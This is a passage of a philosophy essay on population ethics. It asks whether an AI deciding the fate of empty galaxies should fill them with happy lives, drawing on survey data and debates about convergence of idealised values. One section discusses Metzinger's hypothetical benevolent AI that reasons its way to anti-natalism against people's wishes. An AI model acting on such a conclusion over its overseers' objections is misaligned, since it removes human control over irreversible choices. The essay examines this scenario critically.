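If all the new lives would be good, the asymmetry gives the AI no reason to create them and no reason not to. But suppose one per cent of the new people would have welfare −20. The AI would then have a strong reason not to create those 10¹³ people and no reason to create the others. If it can't create the happy people without the miserable ones, it should leave the galaxies empty. A defender of the asymmetry could avoid this conclusion by saying that happy lives can make up for miserable ones, even though happy lives alone give us no reason to create anyone. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* responds to the closely related worry that views on which existence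 can be worse for a person but never better imply that having children is always wrong.

Richard Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, rejects a fundamental asymmetry of this kind. He argues that we have some reason to create good lives, though perhaps less than we have to prevent bad ones. He thinks we feel no duty to have happy children mainly because it would be very demanding, whereas not having a miserable child usually takes little sacrifice. If he is right, intuitions about parents are weak evidence about what to do with space, because an AI could create happy people without anyone having to bear or raise them.

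### Is it always worse to exist?

The philosopher David Benatar is an *anti-natalist*, which means that he thinks it is wrong to bring people into existence. In Benatar, *Every Conceivable Harm*, he bases this partly on four claims:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. It is not bad when there is no pleasure, unless someone is missing out on it.

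Benatar argues that a person who never exists avoids all the pain their life would have contained, which is an advantage. They also go without the pleasure, but this isn't a disadvantage, because nobody exists to be deprived of it. Non-existence therefore has an advantage over existence and no disadvantage. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm, however much pleasure a life contains.

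He argues that these claims explain other things most of us believe, and one of his examples applies directly to empty galaxies. We are sad about people who suffer far away, he says, but "we need not shed any tears for absent happy people on uninhabited planets". Most people would probably agree. However, the neutrality view could explain this just as well, and it might still be worth creating happy people even if we need not mourn their absence.

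One of Benatar's critics, Thaddeus Metz, objects that the amounts of pleasure and pain must matter. Benatar replies that they don't, because pleasure gives existence no advantage over non-existence. Another critic, David Spurrett, points out that many religious people believe in a duty to "be fruitful and multiply", and that some nationalists want more children for the sake of the nation. In Benatar's view, these people aren't having children for the children's own sake, so they are no counterexample. But they show that someone could want to fill the galaxies for reasons unrelated to the welfare of the people who would live there.

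Benatar makes one exception. He thinks a life that contained only good would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between that life and non-existence. An AI might be able to create people with such lives, and then even Benatar would have no objection. Campbell Brown argues that this exception leads to a contradiction. If one painless life has more pleasure than another, Benatar must say that it is better, yet that both are exactly as good as non-existence. Broome found the same problem with treating neutrality as equality.

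### How much does suffering count?

*Suffering-focused views* hold that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or takes absolute priority over it. Many people share the intuition behind these views, that helping someone in agony is more urgent than making a contented person happier.

Suppose again that one per cent of the 10¹⁵ new people have welfare −20 and the rest have welfare 5. The happy people add 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 units per person created, and the miserable ones subtract 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. On the total view, the galaxies are still well worth filling, with a net gain of 4.75 units per person. Leaving them barren is better only if suffering counts more than 4.95 ÷ 0.2 = 24.75 times as heavily as happiness.

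That threshold depends on the share of people who are miserable. If only one new person in 10,000 had welfare −20, suffering would need to count about 2,500 times as heavily as happiness to outweigh it. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness would reject the first future and accept the second. Someone who gives suffering absolute priority would reject any future that contained suffering.

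The calculation also treats a life at welfare 5 as if it contained no suffering. But such a life might contain 15 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If we weighted the suffering inside each life, a weight above 1.5 would then make even the good lives bad. So whether suffering-focused people would oppose filling the galaxies depends on how much happiness and suffering ordinary good lives contain, as well as on how many terrible lives there would be.

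They also have to predict what would happen. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on future suffering, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. His estimate doesn't count happiness. His main reason is that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured much more of it could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would grow unless very few of them suffered. Some of these minds might be animals in simulated ecosystems, where most die in pain soon after birth. Others might be parts of useful programs that happen to work much as pain does in our brains.

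Tomasik considers whether settlers might rescue suffering aliens, though nobody has found any aliens. He also considers whether aliens would settle the galaxies if we left them empty. Suppose settlement by compassionate humans would score −0.5, while settlement by aliens, or by uncaring successors to humanity, would score −1. If there is an even chance that compassionate values would guide our own settlers, settling scores −0.75 on average. Leaving space alone would be worse only if the chance of aliens settling it were above 75 per cent, and Tomasik doubts it is that high.

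His numbers are guesses, and he says he is uncertain whether settlement would increase suffering. The numbers also concern the future we are likely to get, not a universe of reliably happy people. He thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others settle space in return for stronger safeguards, but they could accept that bargain without preferring happy lives to empty space.

### An AI that concludes nobody should exist

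Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that reaches an anti-natalist conclusion by reflecting on our values. The AI is far better than we are at moral reasoning, and it fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. It discovers that the lives of evolved creatures are almost always bad overall, and that self-deception hides this from them. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and infers that people value preventing suffering more than creating happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, the AI concludes that non-existence is best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

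Metzinger expects people would go to war with such an AI rather than accept its conclusion. He thinks we have an *existence bias*, which makes us do almost anything to stay alive, even when it isn't in our best interests. If he is right, a person's idealised values might be very different from what they now believe, since idealisation is supposed to correct such mistakes.

Metzinger isn't predicting that this will happen, and he admits that the AI's discovery about evolved creatures might be false. Even if it were true, new technology might change our brains so that our lives became good overall, though wild animals would still suffer. The discovery matters even less for distant galaxies, because the minds there needn't be products of evolution. Metzinger thinks it is an open question whether anyone could build a conscious AI that reliably didn't suffer. He has argued for a moratorium on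 creating artificial consciousness, because creating it might greatly increase suffering.

Lukas Gloor raises a different objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He agrees that existence bias is a useful idea and thinks there are many reasons to care more about reducing suffering than creating happiness, but he doubts that there is a single correct way to teach an AI to do ethics. If its designers told it to infer people's values from their choices, it would never conclude that people's wish to live was a bias. If they told it to work out what better-informed and more consistent people would want, the designers would still have to choose among many ways of resolving inconsistencies. The AI's conclusion would therefore depend partly on its designers' choices.

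Gloor suggests that we might accept a surprising conclusion if the AI could persuade us by argument, without trickery. If it couldn't, we would have to decide whether to trust its method or our own judgement. This is a good reason not to treat Metzinger's AI as an authority on what people value, and it applies equally to an AI that concluded that everyone wants the galaxies full of happy people.

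Gloor would prefer a future that had broad support, contained comparatively little suffering and included safeguards against disaster. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism. He also says people with suffering-focused values would be very uncooperative if they objected to a utopia because some of its inhabitants wanted to go rock climbing, which involves muscle aches and moments of fear. Someone who takes suffering very seriously can therefore accept a future full of flourishing people, at least as a compromise.

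### Human extinction and untouched nature

Views about human extinction might seem to tell us what people think of empty galaxies, but the two questions are different. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone thinks that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering or early death. They disagree about the state that follows:

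- On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and deaths involved in the process. If everyone freely chose not to have children, there would be nothing bad about it.
- On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity afterwards is an additional loss, which may be far greater than the loss of the last generation.
- On *pro-extinctionist views*, the absence of humanity afterwards is an improvement, although most people with these views would still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

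Torres mostly favours an equivalence view. The barren option doesn't require anyone to die, so someone who holds such a view has no reason to object to it or to prefer it.

People with further-loss views won't all want to fill the galaxies. Those who regret the loss of future happiness will want to, because almost all of it would be in space. Others would regret the end of science, art or friendship, or the loss of the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong. All of these could continue on Earth while the galaxies stayed empty. So the common view that human extinction would be terrible is weaker evidence of agreement about space than it seems.

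Pro-extinctionists differ too. Benatar apparently thinks that a world without people would be positively good, whereas the philosopher Simon Knutsson says that an empty world is the best possible one but still not good. Others care mainly about the environment. They believe that species, ecosystems and landscapes are valuable in themselves and that humans are destroying them.

This environmental argument doesn't obviously apply to lifeless galaxies, which have no species to drive extinct. Someone who values living nature might even want to spread it, as Marshall Savage did in *The Millennial Project* (1994), where he imagined grass and forests growing on worlds that had always been sterile. Tomasik would consider this one of the worst outcomes, because it would also spread the suffering of wild animals.

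Someone who wants to leave empty galaxies alone for nature's sake has to value untouched rock and gas. If they also accept the total view about people, they have to value leaving the galaxies alone at more than 5 × 10¹⁵ units, or 50,000 times the welfare of everyone on Earth. That seems excessive for a landscape no one will see. But someone who thinks we have no reason to create happy people needs to value untouched galaxies only slightly, because they see no competing reason to fill them.

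### Can we ignore the views that are silent?

People who accept the neutrality view don't think that galaxies filled with happy lives are better or worse than empty ones. One might therefore argue that they can't object to filling the galaxies, and that people who want happy lives there should get their way.

This works if a person regards the two options as exactly equal. Suppose Dana cares only about people who will exist whatever the AI does. Those people have welfare 10 whether the AI fills the galaxies with happy lives or leaves them empty, so she is indifferent. Eli accepts the total view and wants the galaxies full. Filling them would please Eli and be no worse in Dana's view. If it also led to a new medicine for people on Earth, Dana would favour it too.

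It can also work for someone who is unsure which view is right. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine a method that weights each view by how likely the person thinks it is and by how much is at stake if it is true. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in Dana's view and 1 per cent confident in Eli's, and that filling the galaxies would lower the welfare of each person on Earth by one unit. The total loss is about 10¹⁰ units, but the expected gain is 1 per cent of 5 × 10¹⁵, which is 5,000 times as large. Greaves and Ord show that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours the options that total and critical-level views prefer, even if the person thinks those views are unlikely.

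However, large numbers can also strengthen the case for leaving space empty. If the only alternative to the total view is a critical level of 6, the total view wins if the person gives it more than a one in six chance of being right. Suppose instead that one per cent of the new people would be miserable, and that the alternative counts suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness. Each new person would then be worth 4.75 on the total view and −15.05 on the alternative. The person would need to be at least 76 per cent confident in the total view before filling the galaxies.

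Incomparability is a more serious obstacle. Consider someone who accepts a neutral range from 0 to 10. If she were merely indifferent to adding lives in that range, a small benefit to Earth would be enough to make her prefer filling the galaxies. But suppose she finds the two options incomparable, and that filling the galaxies would create 10¹⁵ people at level 5 and raise everyone on Earth from 10 to 13. It would be better still to leave Earth at 10 and create the new people at level 6. She doesn't think even this is better than the barren option, so she can't think that the version with the benefit to Earth is better either. Her neutrality cancels the benefit, just as it cancelled the harm in Broome's argument.

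We also can't enter her view as a zero in Greaves and Ord's calculation, because a zero would mean that the two options were equally good, which she denies. She might still let Eli have his way, since she doesn't think that filling the galaxies would be worse. But her lack of objection wouldn't amount to agreement with the verdict, because she doesn't rank happy lives above emptiness.

Setting aside the views that favor neither outcome also doesn't answer the people who prefer emptiness. If one of them values untouched galaxies even slightly, then someone objects to filling them, and Dana's indifference gives us no reason to side with Eli. It therefore matters a great deal how many people hold each view and whether they would still hold it after reflection.

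The table gives each view's verdict on the example, first with all 10¹⁵ new people at welfare 5 and then with one per cent of them at −20.

| View | Rule | All at welfare 5 | One per cent at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Add up everyone's welfare | Fill | Fill |
| Average | Average everyone's welfare | Barren, unless many worse-off beings exist elsewhere | Same |
| Variable value | Multiply the average by a factor that levels off as the population grows | Depends on how soon it levels off | Same |
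| Critical level of 2 | Subtract 2 from each person's welfare, then add up | Fill | Fill |
| Critical level of 6 | Subtract 6 from each person's welfare, then add up | Barren | Barren |
| Neutrality, range 0 to 10 | An outcome is better only if every critical level in the range agrees | Silent | Silent |
| Procreation asymmetry | Reason not to create bad lives, no reason to create good ones | Silent | Barren, unless happy lives can make up for miserable ones |
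| Benatar's anti-natalism | Any life that contains some bad is a harm | Barren, or indifferent if the lives contain nothing bad | Barren |
| Suffering counts 25 times as much | Weight suffering, then add up | Fill, if the good lives contain little suffering | Barren |
| Absolute priority for suffering | Minimise suffering before considering happiness | Barren, unless the lives contain no suffering | Barren |
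| Untouched nature, combined with the total view | Add the value of untouched galaxies to welfare | Barren only if they are worth more than 5 × 10¹⁵ | Barren only if they are worth more than 4.75 × 10¹⁵ |

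## What do people and philosophers say today?

How much each of these views matters for agreement depends on how many people hold it. Psychologists have asked the public whether happy people make the world better, how much misery they would tolerate and how bad it would be if humanity died out. They mostly asked about planets and civilisations rather than galaxies, and most respondents were Americans taking paid online surveys.

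### Does a happy person make the world better?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 Americans. Several used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). In one experiment, 369 people imagined either an empty world or a world of ten billion people, all at 0. They then imagined adding one person at +100 or −100, and rated the new world against the original from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better).

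Adding the happy person to the empty world scored 5.64 on average, and adding the unhappy one scored 2.38. For the full world, the averages were 4.74 and 3.14. In both worlds, participants thought that adding the happy person was an improvement, and that adding the unhappy person was about as bad as adding the happy one was good. These averages fit neither the neutrality view nor the procreation asymmetry. Participants could also answer that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2 per cent did.

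The economist Dean Spears got a similar result in 2019, according to Caviola and colleagues. He described a couple deciding whether to have another child and asked participants which facts about the child's life were morally relevant. Nearly 75 per cent said that both suffering and happiness were, while 15 per cent said that only suffering was.

So the intuition of neutrality, which many philosophers treat as common sense, may not be very common. But many people could hold it even if the average answer doesn't reflect it. The full world is the better model for the choice about space, because billions of people already live on Earth. If everyone had answered either 4 or 6 about the full world, an average of 4.74 would mean that 63 per cent had answered 4, meaning no improvement.

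The wording may matter too. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better). The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a 4 on this one expresses doubt rather than a judgement that the worlds are equally good. Still, people who were confident that happy lives improve the world would probably have given higher answers.

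Enthusiasm for larger populations also fades as the numbers grow. In another experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many inhabitants as the other. Both would have several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average score of 5.12 out of 7, where higher scores favoured the larger population. They only slightly preferred ten million to one million (4.33), and slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population in every pair, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

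The median participant put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1 million or 1.5 million people (the paper gives both figures), far below 10⁵⁸.

However, people who prefer small civilisations might still want the galaxies settled. The experimenters didn't say whether other civilisations existed, so someone who liked a civilisation of a million people might also like a trillion such communities. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions had ruled it out, and crowding is an odd objection to settling space. But if people think a few billion happy lives are enough, they may see no reason to settle space, since Earth already has that many.

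### How much misery is too much?

Participants in another of these experiments imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76 per cent would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. People gave almost the same answer about how much of a single life would have to be happy.

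Torture is probably more intense than falling in love, which could explain the ratio even if people weigh happiness and suffering equally. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran a version with mild feelings. They told participants that the good and bad experiences were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average fell to 62 per cent, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants thought 50 or 51 per cent was enough.

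On average, then, people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but much less extra weight than most suffering-focused philosophers do. In the earlier example, where one new person in a hundred was miserable, suffering had to count nearly 25 times as heavily as happiness before empty galaxies were better, which is far more than a weight of 1.6 or even 3.

In preliminary studies by Caviola and colleagues, participants demanded more happiness before they would push a button to create such a population than when they only judged how good it was. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay from an advocacy group, puts the average demand at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. If one per cent of the people in the galaxies were miserable, there would be 99 happy people for each miserable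 one, which is well above three to one but just short of a hundred to one.

An average like this can mislead, because a few people who demand a million to one will pull it up. Caviola and colleagues also warn that differences in framing might explain part of the change. But the direction of the change makes sense, because a person is responsible for a world's victims if they create it, but not if they only judge it.

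An older pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman found an even stronger reaction. Fourteen people considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said they would refuse no matter how many people got the pleasure. The sample was tiny, and because this button hurts one person to please others, people may have objected to it for the same reason they object to the surgeon.

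Whoever sets the goal of an AI that will fill the galaxies is in the same position as the person at the button. People could therefore agree that a filled universe would be better than an empty one and still refuse to let anyone fill it.

### How bad would it be if humanity died out?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 579 people, in two American groups and one Chinese group, what they would think if humans went extinct in the next hundred years (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). In each group, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, and 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. About 7 per cent of the Americans and 9 per cent of the Chinese participants said it would be good.

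The last group is small, but anyone who argues that nearly everyone would agree has to account for it. We don't know why its members gave that answer. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction is bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Someone could accept all three without wanting humans to settle other stars.

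Schubert and colleagues tried to separate the deaths from the loss of the future, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the gap was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first gap contains four times as many deaths as the second. People who count each death equally and still choose the second gap must think that losing humanity's future is worse than the extra deaths in the first, which amount to 60 per cent of the people alive today.

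Different participants read different versions of the question. The table gives the share in each who thought the second gap was bigger.

| Version | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

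People put more weight on the future when they had fewer immediate deaths to think about, although the US result for sterility was not clearly different from the result for the standard wording. The largest effect came from describing a very good future, in which humanity lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression, and people are much happier than they are now.

This is encouraging for the argument about space, because it suggests that many people ignore the long-term future only until somebody describes it. But it doesn't show that they want to fill galaxies with happy people. In the version with the good future, participants also read that extinction would destroy "all of human knowledge and culture", which the standard wording didn't mention, so some of the change may come from concern for culture rather than for happy people. The description would also fit a long and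 happy future on Earth alone. Even with a utopia at stake, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought the first gap was bigger.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay calls for studies that ask people directly about populating new worlds. Their answers would be a much better guide than answers about extinction.

### Would people let the surgeon operate?

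The contrast also needs evidence that people disagree about cases like the surgeon's. The largest study of this kind, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), is about trolley problems. It collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each visitor saw three cases and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" for each.

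Two of the three cases were Thomson's cases of the passer-by at the switch, one with an ordinary side track and one with a track that loops back towards the five. In the third, a man on a footbridge can save the five by pushing a large person into the path of a runaway boxcar. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent of visitors would sacrifice the one person in the ordinary switch case, 72 per cent in the loop case and 51 per cent in the footbridge case.

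All 42 countries showed the same order. Support varied, especially for the footbridge, and was higher in the United States than in China or Japan. It was also higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Other research has found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, and Awad and colleagues suggest that looking untrustworthy is riskier where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some of the disagreement comes from social pressure, which a person might want to discount on reflection.

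The visitors chose to take part, and they weren't typical of their countries. Among the 20,000 or so who described themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that a horticultural population in Nicaragua also showed high acceptance of sacrificing some people to save more in trolley cases, which suggests that this view isn't limited to young, educated men.

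Philosophers are much less willing to push. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. In the switch case, 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley and 13 per cent towards leaving it alone. In the footbridge case, 22 per cent favoured pushing and 56 per cent opposed it. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear or that neither option was required.

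The footbridge case is the closest of these to the surgeon's, because the man who pushes and the surgeon both need somebody's body to save the five. But the surgeon also betrays a patient who trusted him and gives everyone else a reason to avoid doctors, so he would probably have fewer defenders than the man who pushes. When Thomson put the surgeon's case to people, everybody said he must not operate. Her poll was informal, but together with the footbridge results it suggests that most people reject organ harvesting. Philosophers mainly argue about why it is wrong, though a minority of consequentialists question whether it is.

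Judging by what people say today, they may well agree more about the organ case than about the choice over the galaxies, which weakens the contrast. The footbridge case is a better example of real disagreement, since it split visitors to Moral Machine almost in half.

The organ case can help the argument in a different way, though. It shows that people can widely agree on a verdict even when nobody has found an explanation that satisfies everyone. A Catholic, a follower of Kant and someone who has never read any philosophy can all say that the surgeon should not operate, although their values differ and they would give different reasons. The claim about the galaxies needs only this kind of agreement.

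### What philosophers think about good lives and digital minds

None of the PhilPapers Survey's 100 questions was about population ethics. The survey included a question on moral theories, and respondents could favour more than one. Virtue ethics was favoured by 37 per cent, deontology by 32 per cent and consequentialism by 31 per cent, but none of these theories settles whether to fill the galaxies. A consequentialist who thinks a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a high threshold would leave them empty. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, could gladly fill them if that violated nobody's rights.

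Philosophers come closer to agreeing about what makes a life go well. 53 per cent favoured *objective list* theories, on which things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Another 19 per cent thought that well-being is getting what one wants, and only 13 per cent that it is having pleasant experiences. When asked whether they would enter an *experience machine*, which could give them any experiences they liked while cutting them off from reality, 77 per cent said no and 13 per cent said yes. Most of these philosophers would presumably be disappointed by galaxies filled with simple pleasure, though they could still prefer them to nothing.

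The largest estimates of how many lives space could support assume that the new people would run on computers, which raises the question of whether they would exist at all. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 54 per cent of philosophers thought that replacing your brain with a digital emulation would kill you, and 28 per cent thought you would survive. But the question was about whether the original person survives, so a philosopher could answer "death" and still believe that the emulation was a new person with a good life.

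A more relevant question was which kinds of beings include some that are conscious. In 2020, only 3 per cent of respondents chose current AI systems. For future AI systems, 39 per cent said yes and 27 per cent said no, with the rest undecided or giving other answers. If those who said no are right, and emulated people would not be conscious either, then galaxies full of computers running "happy lives" would be as empty as the barren option. This disagreement is at least partly about facts, so it might disappear once people knew more. But if no evidence could reveal whether a computer is conscious, people might still disagree after learning everything they could.

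### Wording, order and second thoughts

Most people had never considered these questions before, and some participants misunderstood them. In one of the experiments on population size, Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 of 622 people because they couldn't say what 0 meant on the happiness scale. Of these, 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness. In another, fewer than half noticed that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 have the same total happiness. The researchers found the same patterns with and without the people who made mistakes like these.

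Contradictions are harder to deal with. Participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average they preferred the second world, which has a better average but twice as many people in torment. Yet when asked in general terms, they said it was bad to add unhappy people, even people less unhappy than those who already existed. Thirty-five per cent of participants contradicted themselves in this way. A person's idealised values can't include both answers. Most people would presumably give up their preference for the second world, but we can't know from the survey, because nobody showed the participants the contradiction and asked how they would resolve it.

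A population's apparent priorities can change with the way a question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. Another group of respondents ranked reducing the risk alongside seven other issues and, on average, put it sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

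The order of questions matters too. Coleman and colleagues asked people how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. Other participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everybody in a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. But when asked to choose between preventing extinction and spending on things like schools and hospitals, the two groups gave almost the same answers. People can apparently change an abstract judgement without changing the practical one that should follow from it.

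A few of the studies tested how thinking harder affects people's answers. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their gut and others to think long and hard. Both groups compared 1,000 blissful people with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy but still had lives worth living. On a scale where 7 meant the larger population was much better, the gut group averaged 3.33 and the reflective group 3.91. Reflection weakened the preference for leaving the extra people out, but it didn't produce a preference for including them.

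Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test with tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. They also surveyed 71 people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction or similar disasters their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the standard wording and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought losing the future made the bigger difference. These people have thought about extinction far more than most, but they may have joined the cause because they already held that view.

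Philosophers have spent longer reflecting than most people, and they don't seem to be converging quickly. Among those who took both the 2009 and the 2020 PhilPapers surveys, support for most positions changed by less than two points relative to the average for all answers to the same question. Bourget and Chalmers think this fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Across comparable departments, support for not turning the trolley rose by about six points relative to support for turning it, so agreement on that question has weakened a little.

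These surveys suggest that reflection would start from a mild belief that happy people make the world better, some extra concern about suffering, and a suspicion of very large numbers. The evidence comes almost entirely from the United States, with a little from Britain and China, but the claim about idealised values covers everyone. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the experiments on population ethics, called the experiments a strong start but wanted more work before drawing confident conclusions about what people in general think.

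To learn about idealised values, researchers would need a more ambitious study. They could show people their own contradictory answers, give them weeks to discuss the arguments with others, and present those arguments to different groups in different orders. If the groups came to the same view about what to do with the galaxies, that would be evidence of agreement on reflection. If each group's view depended on which argument it heard first, there might be no single answer for an AI to find.

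## Would reflection bring people closer together?

Surveys measure people's views before reflection, so they don't show what people would conclude after it. If people corrected every mistake in their views about what should happen to the galaxies, they might all come to prefer filling them with happy lives to leaving them empty, or they might disagree more sharply than before. Philosophers have argued for about thirty years over the more general question of whether fully rational people would all want the same things.

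### Fully rational people

The moral philosopher Michael Smith claimed in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people would agree on reflection. Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith had given no good reason to believe this.

On Smith's account, fully rational people have no false beliefs, have every relevant true belief and deliberate correctly. To deliberate correctly, they must imagine the options properly, not be depressed or apathetic, and care whether their desires are coherent and justified. This account is close to the definition of idealised values. None of the conditions requires anyone to want a particular thing, because such a requirement would make convergence true by definition.

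Sobel first asked how much convergence Smith had in mind. Two people might both want to listen to music, or they might both want to play the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. The second agreement is much "thicker" than the first. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but agreement that thin isn't very interesting. The verdict that happy lives are better than emptiness is somewhere in between. It leaves open what the lives are like, but it is thick enough that an anti-natalist such as Benatar can't accept it.

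Differences of taste cause another problem. Smith prefers beer to wine and doesn't expect everyone to agree. He said this didn't matter, because if he preferred wine, he too would have a reason to go to a bar that served good wine. But not all preferences work like this. The philosopher Allan Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. In contrast, he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Gibbard calls the second kind of preference an *ideal*. Sobel argued that full convergence would require people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and to have the same ideals.

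Someone who wants the galaxies left untouched may hold this as a taste, like a preference for beer, in which case she shouldn't mind an AI filling them once she has stopped caring. If she holds it as an ideal, she wants them left alone even if everyone, herself included, comes to prefer them full. People with strong views about whether anyone should exist probably hold them as ideals rather than tastes.

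Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel thought that much of this agreement had causes other than good arguments. The arguments often contained errors of fact or logic. Their audience was often in a poor position to object, or already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and upbringing. Some speakers were persuasive for reasons unrelated to whether they were right, and a great many relied on religious authority. Smith would need several historical cases in which good arguments led radically different cultures to agree.

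However, Smith needed far more agreement than the argument about space does. He wanted every possible rational agent to converge, not just every human. Otherwise, Sobel remarked, we could make ourselves right by killing the people who disagreed. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that this requires unanimity, so Smith's view is vulnerable to a single rational criminal who doesn't care about his victims. The argument about space can still hold if a few humans disagree, and it doesn't require aliens to agree.

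The philosopher Sharon Street argues that there could be *ideally coherent eccentrics*, people whose strange values contain no inconsistency. In an example she borrows from Derek Parfit, a man cares about his own pain as much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He needn't have any false beliefs, and Street argues that if his values are consistent, he isn't making a mistake about what he has reason to do. Someone who likes empty galaxies is much less eccentric than this man, and their values could be consistent too.

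In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now calls his attempt to show that rational people would converge "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them started from a bad premise, we would need to know which moral conclusions were correct, but we were supposed to learn that from convergence. In 1994 Smith had blamed group-think and intellectual arrogance for such disagreements. He now admits that he couldn't say what either of these was without assuming which moral conclusions were correct.

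Shinger and Shcanlon might not agree about the galaxies either. Shinger would want to fill them with people. Shcanlon might see no reason for or against creating anyone, because a person who never exists can't reject a principle.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. A parasite can be good or bad as a parasite, depending on how well it lives off its host. He argues that agents can likewise be better or worse as agents, depending on how reliably they can learn about the world and act on their reasons. He thinks this leads to moral obligations that bind every agent capable of reflection. On his account, an ideal agent would want to help ensure that agents can use these capacities, and would not want to interfere when they do. Even if he is right, his argument is mainly about how we should treat agents who already exist, which is a separate question from whether we should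 create more.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Smith's argument fails, but people might still agree after reflection. Reflection would settle some factual disputes, such as whether a computer can be conscious, though the answers could turn people for or against filling the galaxies.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* also points out that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a lot on morality. It predicts more agreement about whether slavery is wrong than about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and suggests that moral questions matter more for CEV because people can choose their own ice cream. The choice about space is a moral question, but an extreme one, and the same piece accepts that moral disagreement tends to grow when people push things to extremes.

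The bolder *convergent morality thesis* holds that the idealised values of a sizeable fraction of possible minds, including ours, would roughly coincide. One proponent gives it a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent two years earlier, but doesn't regard either figure as robust.

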